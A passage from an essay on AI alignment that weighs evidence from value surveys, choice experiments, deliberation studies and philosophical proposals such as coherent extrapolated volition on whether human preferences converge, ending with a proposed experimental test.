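| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 4.08 | 3.91 | 4.39 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.99 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that samples from more than 50 countries ranked values in a similar order. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction ranked as the most important, and power and tradition as the least. In 83% of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the worldwide order.

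The averages in the table are also highly correlated, at 0.95 for the United States and China, 0.87 for the United States and Malaysia, and 0.82 for China and Malaysia. Some of this agreement comes from power, which people in all three countries rate lowest by a clear margin. For the other nine values, the correlation between the United States and China is still 0.91, but it falls to 0.50 for the United States and Malaysia and 0.58 for China and Malaysia.

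The surveys support the claim that people share abstract variables, because respondents in very different societies understand the same ten values. They give less reason to think that even broader variables would increase agreement. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbours such as tradition and conformity are compatible and opposite values conflict. The group called openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) is opposite the group called conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and universalism and benevolence are opposite power and achievement. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience these conflicts.

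Averaging removes independent disagreements, such as differing tastes in unrelated dishes. But people who rate tradition highly also tend to rate conformity highly. So if one person cares more about tradition than another, merging the neighbouring values into "conservation" will probably preserve much of that difference. Reducing ten values to four broader groups therefore doesn't necessarily make people's priorities more alike.

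### Similar averages, different people

Research on values suggests that people can exaggerate how much nationality matters. In a Canadian survey, three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own. But in 2011 Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found that a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation in values between individuals. At those percentages, two people from the same country typically differ only about 1–6% less than two people drawn from all the countries together. Hanel, Maio and colleagues took Fischer and Schwartz's result as the starting point for *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018). The figures from Elster and colleagues fit the same range, with country explaining about 3% of the variation in their respondents' ratings of power and about 7% for benevolence.

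Individuals within a country can differ widely even when country averages are similar. Americans' ratings of power had a standard deviation of 1.27 points. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, about one American in six rates power above 4.2, roughly the average American rating of achievement. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports that individuals' priorities differ substantially and finds it surprising that most societies nevertheless rank values similarly on average.

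The surprise is smaller once we consider what averaging over people does. Suppose that the value profiles of any two people, whichever country they come from, have a correlation of *r*. The average profiles of two groups of *n* people then have a correlation of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is only 0.02, two people have almost nothing in common, yet the averages of two groups of 200 people still have a correlation of 0.80. If *r* is 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.91. Averaging can therefore reveal a slight shared tendency while removing nearly all the disagreement between individuals. The convergence hypothesis is about individuals, so similar national averages are much weaker evidence for it than a correlation of 0.80 suggests.

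### What a value brings to mind

People can also rate a value equally highly but associate it with different things. Hanel and colleagues point out that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries, but support gender equality less strongly. In most of those countries, people who cared more about equality in general also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

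A value's instantiations are the concrete behaviours and situations that people take to exemplify it. Hanel and colleagues first asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which a value would be important, who would be there and what they would do. The study covered 23 of the more specific values in Schwartz's theory, such as honesty and wealth, and each participant answered for four of them.

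Some answers reflected local conditions. Brazilians associated success with passing a competitive entrance exam and family security with electric fences. Indians mentioned caste in connection with equality. Brazilians often described wealth in terms of a good family life, and they understood social power more as social responsibility.

The researchers had expected people in different countries to give different examples of the same value, but found few large differences. They found seven examples that at least half the participants in Brazil gave, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India. Only two examples differed between countries by 50 percentage points or more: 62% of Brazilian and 3% of Indian participants named putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, and 57% of British and 6% of Indian participants named art as an example of creativity. Answers varied so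 much within each country that national differences were hard to detect, especially with only about 30 to 40 people per value in each country. Many Indian participants also wrote in a second language, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers.

A second study, with 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom, tested whether people could recognize examples from the other country. Participants saw an example, such as "saving water", and picked which of six values it promoted, or answered "don't know". The researchers counted a match as correct only if significantly more people chose the original value than any other answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples, and British participants 110 of 137. The British matched 37 of the 56 examples that had come mainly from Brazil, and the Brazilians 34 of the 46 that had come mainly from Britain.

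There were five large disagreements. In one, 83% of British participants matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" with freedom, while 84% of Brazilians matched it with self-discipline. British participants mostly matched travelling with freedom, and Brazilians mostly matched it with pleasure.

Apart from such cases, people in the two countries seem to match behaviours to abstract values in much the same way. But the task was fairly easy, since the five wrong values on each list were chosen at random. It also tested whether people link behaviours to the same values, not whether they want the same things. Someone who thinks recycling is a waste of time can still see which value it is meant to serve. People also don't disagree just because different examples come to mind first, since a Brazilian who thinks of saving water and a Briton who thinks of recycling may well approve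 of both.

### From general priorities to particular decisions

If abstract values guided people's choices in a simple way, we could predict those choices from a questionnaire about their values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with a dataset called Re³Culture. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Then, for each of several concrete situations in areas such as family, work and religion, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote what they thought should be done.

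The researchers then checked whether participants ranked pairs of values the same way in decisions as on the questionnaire. For example, if a participant's questionnaire put security above self-direction, they checked whether security also came first when both were relevant to a decision. The questionnaire order was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own questionnaires were more accurate than those of people with very different priorities, so they contained some information about the participants, but not much.

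Measurement error may be part of the problem. Participants described the relevant values in many ways, and a language model translated their answers into Schwartz's ten. Mistakes in this step would push the result towards 50%, but they are unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship. For a true accuracy of 80% to appear as 53%, errors would have to reverse the order of 45% of the pairs. Even a true accuracy of 60% would require them to reverse 35%.

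The average ranking of values also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal choices and the course of one's life, self-direction received much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

This reversal shows that people don't apply one fixed ranking of values everywhere, but it is compatible with convergence. A person can consistently want strangers to obey the law and want to choose their own career. Many people may even share this pattern, since the figures are averages over all four cultures. If so, they agree about something more specific than "conformity" or "self-direction", such as conformity in public life and independence in private life, and describing their preferences using only the ten general values would hide that agreement.

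The sample also made differences between cultures easy to find, because participants chose situations where they expected their own culture to differ from others. Even so, questionnaire answers differed nearly as much between demographic groups within a culture as between cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' measure).

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing agreement at the two levels in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave 47 people in the United States a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory and more than 100 scenarios taken from requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a father plans to introduce his three-year-old son to a new girlfriend without consulting the boy's mother. Participants chose among four actions, each representing a different value, and the researchers counted how often each person chose each value.

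Correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some people were nearly opposites, and the correlations were widely spread on both the questionnaire and the scenarios. If abstraction produced agreement, people should have been clearly more alike on the questionnaire than on the scenarios, but Huang and colleagues report no such pattern.

The test is limited because the scenario scores are counts of the same ten values, so they are already an abstract summary of what people chose. The scores are also noisy, since participants who saw a scenario twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Noise makes people's choices look more different than they are, which should have helped the convergence hypothesis by making agreement on the questionnaire look higher in comparison.

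The group's average questionnaire scores also correlated at only 0.41 with the values participants chose in the scenarios. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing one's values and acting on them. But with only ten values to compare, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance, and participants were choosing actions for a stranger on Reddit rather than acting themselves.

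### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

People sometimes agree about what to do but disagree about why. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin describe a commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Its eleven members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists with different religious and philosophical views. Jonsen was a member, and Toulmin worked for the commission. They recall that the members usually agreed about particular kinds of research, such as research on children or prisoners, but gave different reasons and disagreed when they turned to general principles.

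The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such cases "incompletely theorized agreements". In a 1995 article with that title, he describes people who all want to protect endangered species. Some think people have duties to nature, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others hope an obscure plant will one day yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thinks judges often do well to decide cases this way, because they have little time and need to live with their disagreements.

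Yao and colleagues give a similar example. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with whether information was accurate and verifiable, and the second with public safety and social order. The researchers had searched for pairs of participants who gave similar answers but held different values, so the example shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

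Another of their results suggests that it may be common. A language model judged 95.3% of participants' answers to be compatible with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each participant's top two values, the model still judged 84.5% of the answers compatible. Most answers would therefore have made sense with either value first, so we can infer little about someone's priorities from what they decided.

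In these examples, people agree on concrete cases but disagree on abstract principles, which seems to contradict the convergence hypothesis. But upward translation limits this kind of disagreement, because it derives abstract utilities from concrete ones. Two people who gave every concrete state the same utility and used the same probabilities would have to agree at every higher level too, whatever principles they professed.

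There are two ways to reconcile this with what Jonsen and Toulmin observed. The members' principles may have been explanations of their judgements rather than preferences about abstract states. If a Catholic and a utilitarian want exactly the same protections for prisoners, their different reasons needn't give them different utility functions, so their disagreement about principles is harmless to the hypothesis. Alternatively, the principles may lead to different preferences, but only in cases that the commission never considered, much as Alexander's train lines share a track before they separate. That would be a serious problem for the hypothesis. We can't tell from the commission's recommendations which explanation is right. The members had also discussed the cases together under pressure to produce a report, which probably made them agree more.

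Sunstein also describes the opposite, where people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. They may all support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He notes that such agreements help people write constitutions. Agreement can therefore be easier on principles or on particular cases, depending on what people are trying to do. A legislature that needs a text everyone can sign has reason to choose general words, while a court that needs a verdict has reason to leave general questions open.

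### What the ratings leave out

People can rate every value highly without giving anything up. In the table, the average American and the average Malaysian each rated nine of the ten values above 4 out of 6. Researchers often subtract each person's overall average to find out which values matter more to that person than others. This ranks the values but doesn't show how much of one the person would give up for another. Two people could both rate self-direction at 6 and security at 5, even if only one of them would accept constant surveillance to halve the murder rate.

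People who give a value the same rating can also have opposed interests. Schwartz defines hedonism in terms of pleasure for oneself and benevolence in terms of the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact, so both values are agent-relative. Benevolence is among the most highly rated values in most countries, but two parents who rate it equally highly may be competing for the same school place for their children. Universalism fits the hypothesis better because it concerns everyone's welfare.

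Some respondents may describe themselves too favourably. Elster and colleagues asked people to rate "most other people" as well as themselves. Americans gave power an average of 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others, and the Chinese and Malaysian respondents also thought that others cared more about it. The two averages would be about equal if everyone had rated both accurately, so people either understate their own interest in power or overestimate other people's.

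Elster and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing earlier studies that found little sign of people adjusting their reported values to make a good impression. They add that people judge the values of friends and family quite accurately but make mistakes about strangers. The gap alone can't show which explanation is right. If people do understate their interest in power, then some of the agreement between countries is agreement about what sounds good. But the similarity doesn't depend entirely on how people describe themselves, since the American and Malaysian averages correlate at 0.87 for people's own values and at 0.77 for the values they attribute to others.

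Abstract values can be worded so generally that people on both sides of an argument appeal to the same one. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a factory that pollutes a region but also provides jobs. One person defends it because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. They may disagree about the facts, such as how harmful the pollution is, or weigh health and income differently. In either case, a survey that recorded only how much each cares about the community would count them as agreeing.

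### Language models as a check on the questionnaires

Language models provide some separate evidence about the questionnaires, because researchers can ask the same model each question many times and change only the wording or format. Huang and colleagues tested ten models from American and Chinese companies, as well as people. The models made nearly the same choices across 3,000 scenarios, with pairwise correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Their questionnaire answers were less alike, and those of Google's Gemini had an average correlation of only 0.70 with the other models' answers. A questionnaire can therefore make respondents look different even when they make almost identical choices.

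The models' questionnaire scores also varied more with the wording of the instructions, by about 9% compared with 2.5% for the scenario choices. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.32.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in ten newer models, using scenarios that put two values in conflict, such as a dam that would make one country dominant but damage its neighbours' ecosystems. Benevolence and tradition were more important in the scenarios than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while power and conformity were less important for nine and universalism for eight. Another language model scored the answers, but its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

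The models' results are a reason to be careful with conclusions based only on questionnaires, since the same respondent can show different priorities in general ratings and in concrete conflicts. They aren't evidence that people have the same gap, or that people's values converge as the models' choices do. Companies train language models on similar text by similar methods, and it is unclear what a model's answer means when it rates how much a person "is like me".

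## Whether reflection brings values together, and how to test the hypothesis

Surveys and choice experiments record people's current values, but people who disagree today might come to want the same things if they knew more and thought for longer. This is the claim of convergence on reflection, and the best-known proposal connected with it is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

### Coherent extrapolated volition

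Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a very powerful AI system should do if its programmers have no special claim to moral wisdom. In his first example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

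CEV applies this idea to everybody and to everything they might learn. The AI system would estimate what people would want if four things were true of them:

- They knew more, like a Fred who has looked inside the boxes.
- They thought faster and better, and so noticed easier ways to get what they want.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people, his volition doesn't include Steve's death.
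- They had grown up further together, since people's values develop through contact with others.

The system would then act only where people's volitions agreed strongly enough. In the original scheme, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could cancel a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something required less agreement than bringing it about. (Within two days Yudkowsky had demoted these rules to details that humanity's volition might choose for itself.)

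Reflection and abstraction deal with different kinds of disagreement. The pizza lover and the seafood lover could learn every fact about food and still order different dishes, but their preferences match when described abstractly enough to leave out the dish. Upward translation would average Fred's wish to kill Steve in with his other preferences, whereas extrapolation removes it. Reflection could therefore lead people to agree even about concrete things, and people could agree about abstract goals today without reflecting.

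Yudkowsky suggests that volitions might agree because some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks that goodwill adds up across people, while hatred cancels out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other. This resembles the earlier result that a little concern for every stranger can make two people's utility functions very similar.

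Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the system should stop instead of forcing an answer. He thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would find a single grand moral theory, and he worried that a selfish 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the system as one that combines all the stable sets of values people might reach by reflecting, then looks for what has the most coherent support among them. This allows for many endpoints and requires much less than a shared utility function. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could work as what he calls emergency first aid, for instance by preventing a catastrophe, even if people never agreed about the best possible world.

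A simple model shows how much reflection could do. Suppose that a person's present utility for a state of the world is the sum of the value they would give it after reflection, with variance *V*, and an independent error, with variance *M*. If two people's reflective values have correlation *ρ* and their errors have correlation *κ*, their present correlation is

(*ρV* + *κM*) / (*V* + *M*).

Perfect reflection removes the errors and leaves a correlation of *ρ*. Suppose *V* is 1, *M* is 2 and *ρ* is 0.3. If people's errors are unrelated, reflection raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, which is still far from agreement. If their errors have a correlation *κ* of 0.9, because they had the same teachers or feared the same censors, reflection lowers the overall correlation from 0.7 to 0.3, since most of their agreement came from shared mistakes.

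### How values become simpler

That model assumes that a person's reflective values already exist and that removing errors reveals them. Reflection may also create new values. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), describes one way this could happen. A person systematizes their values when they start to see them as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader value, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The person has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values they already have.

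His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, along with many other things. They then decide that welfare is what really matters, because it seems to explain most of their other moral views. They now value honesty only as a means to welfare, and they start lying whenever a lie is useful.

A commenter under the post argued that this process is just upward translation, and described the same procedure as Ruthenis, which might leave only "eudaimonia" at the top. In the commenter's version, the concrete values survive. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob might find it useful to improve the whole human economy, but would do it for Alice and Bob. Ngo replied that a higher-level idea often changes the ones beneath it. For example, people had a vague notion that organisms were well fitted to their environments, and Darwin's theory replaced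 it with a different, more precise one. Moral rules can be vague in the same way, since a person with two conflicting rules may have no answer about which takes priority until they systematize.

Both processes probably occur. The convert to utilitarianism now makes different choices about lying, so the conversion did more than redescribe a fixed set of wants. An experiment that asks people to think about abstract values may therefore change the concrete preferences it was meant to summarize.

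Systematization needn't make people's values more alike. If two friends have the same views about honesty but one cares more about simplicity and the other about conservatism, the first could become a utilitarian who lies while the second goes on telling the truth. Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which someone who valued friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends. Two people who did this would then have less in common. He also notes that people seldom feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, which is a difficulty for a hypothesis that starts from preferences about pizza.

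### Reasons to doubt convergence on reflection

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the belief that most people's values would converge if they reflected on them as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He reaches this view by applying to people a common argument about AI systems.

1. The world corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions. It doesn't correct values in this way.
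2. An AI system with a tangle of motives could therefore reflect its way to any of a great many consistent sets of values.
3. Human minds are also tangles of motives, and people resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on accidents.
4. People who reflect could therefore end up with different values too.

Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and even read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. He also points out that people want many things for themselves, their families and their communities. Reflection might weaken these wants, but somebody would have to show that it does.

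Carlsmith agrees that people have far more in common with one another than with an AI system, including their genes, bodies and upbringing, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. He also expects that many people, given total control, would produce a far better world than a paperclip maximizer. His argument puts the burden of proof on believers in convergence without showing that people would diverge. Believers can point out that people often accept arguments their former selves would have found persuasive, and that strangers who reflect sometimes move in the same direction. But conformity could produce the same pattern, especially among people who read and admire one another.

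Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, are more hostile to the idea. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they argue that much work on AI alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. In their own framework, disagreement is permanent, and courts, legislatures and customs hold societies together by managing conflict.

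Leibo and colleagues cite research on disagreements that seem to persist despite more education, information and time to think. Their examples include whether humans have souls, which Christians affirm and Buddhists deny, and whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards for effort. This is a good reason not to assume convergence, but the extra information and time that real people get are tiny compared with the amounts hypothesized in CEV. The criticism also only partly applies to Yudkowsky, who allowed that volitions might never agree.

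They go further than necessary in refusing to assume convergence even on factual questions. Someone could expect people to agree eventually about what causes malaria and still doubt that they will agree about fairness. But they also say researchers should study whether long conversations end in agreement instead of assuming an answer, and people on either side can accept that.

### The moral graph

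Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out which values people consider wiser than others. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including one asking for advice about an abortion.

1. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the reply should take into account, and about choices the participant had made in their own life.
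2. It summarized the answers as a *values card*, which lists what the person pays attention to when choosing in that kind of situation. The card leaves out purely practical matters, such as whether a restaurant is open.
3. Participants saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in a particular situation.
4. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which each link runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser for that situation.

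By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, after learning to choose by A, the person no longer needs B. This could be because A makes clear what was important about B or balances B against other values.

Values cards are more detailed than the words people usually use for values. "Honesty", for instance, becomes three cards. One person attends to how strong the evidence is, another to whether the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues think much disagreement about values arises because people live in different situations, so they look for agreement by adding detail about the situation, whereas Ruthenis's method removes detail. If Klingefjord and colleagues are right, averaging the three kinds of honesty into one abstract value would lose the information needed to reconcile them.

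Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone having to decide beforehand who the experts were.

But a person can think a procedure fair and still disagree with its result, as voters do after losing an honest election. To measure agreement, we would need to know how often two participants independently gave the same answer about the same pair of cards. If 70% of people considered one card wiser and 30% the other, two random participants would agree 58% of the time, even though nearly all participants might call the outcome fair.

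The chatbot also changes the subject when a participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", and asks about meaningful choices in the participant's own life. Two people might then agree that a chatbot should help a pregnant girl find someone wise to talk to, and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal. Their agreement may reflect values they really share, or the interview may have left out the part of the question that divides them.

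In 2025, members of the same group published a position paper on "full-stack alignment", which means aligning institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. They argue that utility functions and preference orderings represent values poorly and that richer models are needed. This challenges the convergence hypothesis's use of a utility function more than it provides another test of whether people agree.

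### Deliberation and the passage of time

Studies of deliberation come closer to testing reflection, because they ask people the same questions before and after. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and also questioned a control group that didn't take part. The participants' views on policy became much less polarized. They also came to feel warmer towards the other party, but people can feel warmer towards their opponents without agreeing with them on anything.

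An earlier study of a series of such events, by Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013), shows why it matters what kind of agreement researchers measure. It measured how close the participants were to having *single-peaked* preferences, which means that the options can be placed along one line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the line runs from low to medium to high taxes. Somebody who ranks them high, low, medium doesn't fit this pattern. Two people who rank them low, medium, high and high, medium, low both fit it, although they want opposite things.

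List and colleagues found that deliberation brought groups closer to single-peakedness but didn't generally increase agreement about which option was best. So discussion seems to help people see a question in terms of the same variable, but the convergence hypothesis also requires them to rank that variable's values alike. Both studies asked about policies over a few days, so they provide little evidence about what people would want after years of thought.

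National values have moved apart over the decades. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev examined seven waves of the World Values Survey, covering 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

This counts against the idea that trade, education and the internet are giving everyone the same values. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because people don't necessarily think more carefully as time passes. Countries' values can also diverge for a while before they converge. If two countries both move from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale of tolerance, but one starts 20 years earlier, a survey halfway through would find that the gap between them had grown. The regional pattern suggests that countries are also following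 their neighbours, so differences in timing probably don't explain all of the divergence.

### A test that the hypothesis could fail

None of these studies compares agreement about concrete outcomes with agreement about abstract ones in a way that could clearly count against the hypothesis that preferences converge as they become more abstract. The following design would make such a comparison.

**The researchers fix the abstract variables first.** One team writes 256 short descriptions of how a society might be, covering food, work, family, religion, government and war. Each describes what happens to everyone, so that two people who each want to be rich themselves don't count as agreeing. A second team, drawn from several countries and with no information about anybody's preferences, groups the descriptions by what happens in them, first into 64 groups, then 16, then 4. It publishes the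 groups before the survey begins. The labels can include facts that an observer could check, such as "most people enjoy their meals", but not words such as "good" or "meaningful" that respondents could interpret differently.

Respondents choose between options, including gambles, because ratings would let them approve of everything. For example, they might choose between a free but dangerous society for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a free and safe one and a 30% chance of a dictatorship. This measures how much they prefer one outcome to another as well as how they rank them. When a question is about an abstract state, everyone sees the same probabilities for the concrete states it covers, so that different beliefs about those probabilities can't produce a false agreement. The researchers also calculate each person's utilities for abstract states from their choices between concrete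 ones, and check whether these match the person's direct answers. Strictly, the hypothesis is about the calculated utilities.

To correct for unreliable answers, respondents answer some questions again two weeks later. Answers about cells will probably be more consistent than answers about single states, particularly if the answers about cells are averages of many choices, and this alone makes agreement look higher. The standard correction divides the correlation between two people by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between a person's first and second sets of answers. Suppose two people have a correlation of 0.20 at the concrete level, where both have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.36 at the abstract level, where both have a reliability of 0.9. Both correlations become 0.40 after correction, so the two people agree no more at the abstract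 level than at the concrete level.

One test compares the published grouping with random ones. A computer sorts the same 256 descriptions into random cells of the same sizes, thousands of times. Random grouping shrinks what two people have in common and what divides them at about the same rate, so on average their correlation stays about the same. The published grouping should produce more agreement than at least 95% of the random ones. If it doesn't, any increase in agreement has little to do with the abstract variables meant to explain it.

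**Predicting new people's choices.** The researchers fit a single utility function over the 16 cells to half of the respondents, then use it to predict how the other half will choose between pairs of concrete societies from different cells. The function should also predict choices in countries whose data weren't used to fit it. A realistic upper limit is how well a person's own earlier answers predict their choices. If those answers predict 80% of the choices, guessing predicts 50% and the shared function predicts 74%, then the shared function has captured 24 of the 30 available percentage points. If the shared function predicts only 56%, while a separate function for each country predicts 75%, preferences have converged within countries but not across them.

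A single sadist is enough to refute the strong version of the hypothesis, so the researchers need to decide in advance what result would support the weaker claim about most people. A reasonable threshold is a corrected correlation of at least 0.9 between the shared function and a person's utilities, for at least three quarters of people. The test should use the level with 16 cells, because agreement about only four could too easily happen by chance. It should also report what share of the variation in each person's utilities lies between cells. If the share is 5%, people could agree perfectly about the cells and still care mostly about things on which they differ. Some of the 256 societies should be extreme, because agreement about familiar cases may not last when a shared goal is pursued much further.

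Testing the effect of reflection requires a separate experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read and think alone, to discuss the questions in small groups, or to do neither, and then measure their concrete and abstract preferences again. The groups have no contact with each other and hear the arguments in different orders, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of reflection from conformity within a group. If the correlation between the preferences of members of the same group rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the correlation between members of different groups stays at 0.3, each group has settled on its own view.

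### What each result would mean

The researchers can use the same data to test the four claims that are easiest to confuse. They can also ask whether participants found the process fair, but the answers shouldn't count for or against any of the four claims.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences converge through abstraction | Corrected agreement rises at higher levels, beats random groupings, reaches the pass mark and predicts new people's choices | Corrected agreement rises no more than with random groupings, or stays well below the pass mark |
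| Preferences converge on reflection | People from groups that never met become more alike, whatever order they heard the arguments in | Separate groups settle on different values, or people become less alike |
| People can compromise | People with opposed utility functions prefer the same deal to what each would get without one | No available deal is better for everyone than having none |
| Aggregation gives a definite answer | The same options come out best under a wide range of weights and zero points | The best option changes with the weights or zero points |

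Some combined answer always exists, so the claim about aggregation is about whether that answer is stable. The claims about reflection and compromise cover only the amount of reflection and the deals in the experiment. For example, if a weekend of discussion changed nothing, we still wouldn't know what a century of it might do.

Agreement might also peak at a middle level of abstraction, as in the earlier example of two people who agreed about ways of life but not about what life is for. If agreement were highest with 16 cells and lower with four, that would refute the idea that preferences become more alike the more generally we describe them. But an AI system designed to serve many people would still have a good reason to use the 16-cell description.
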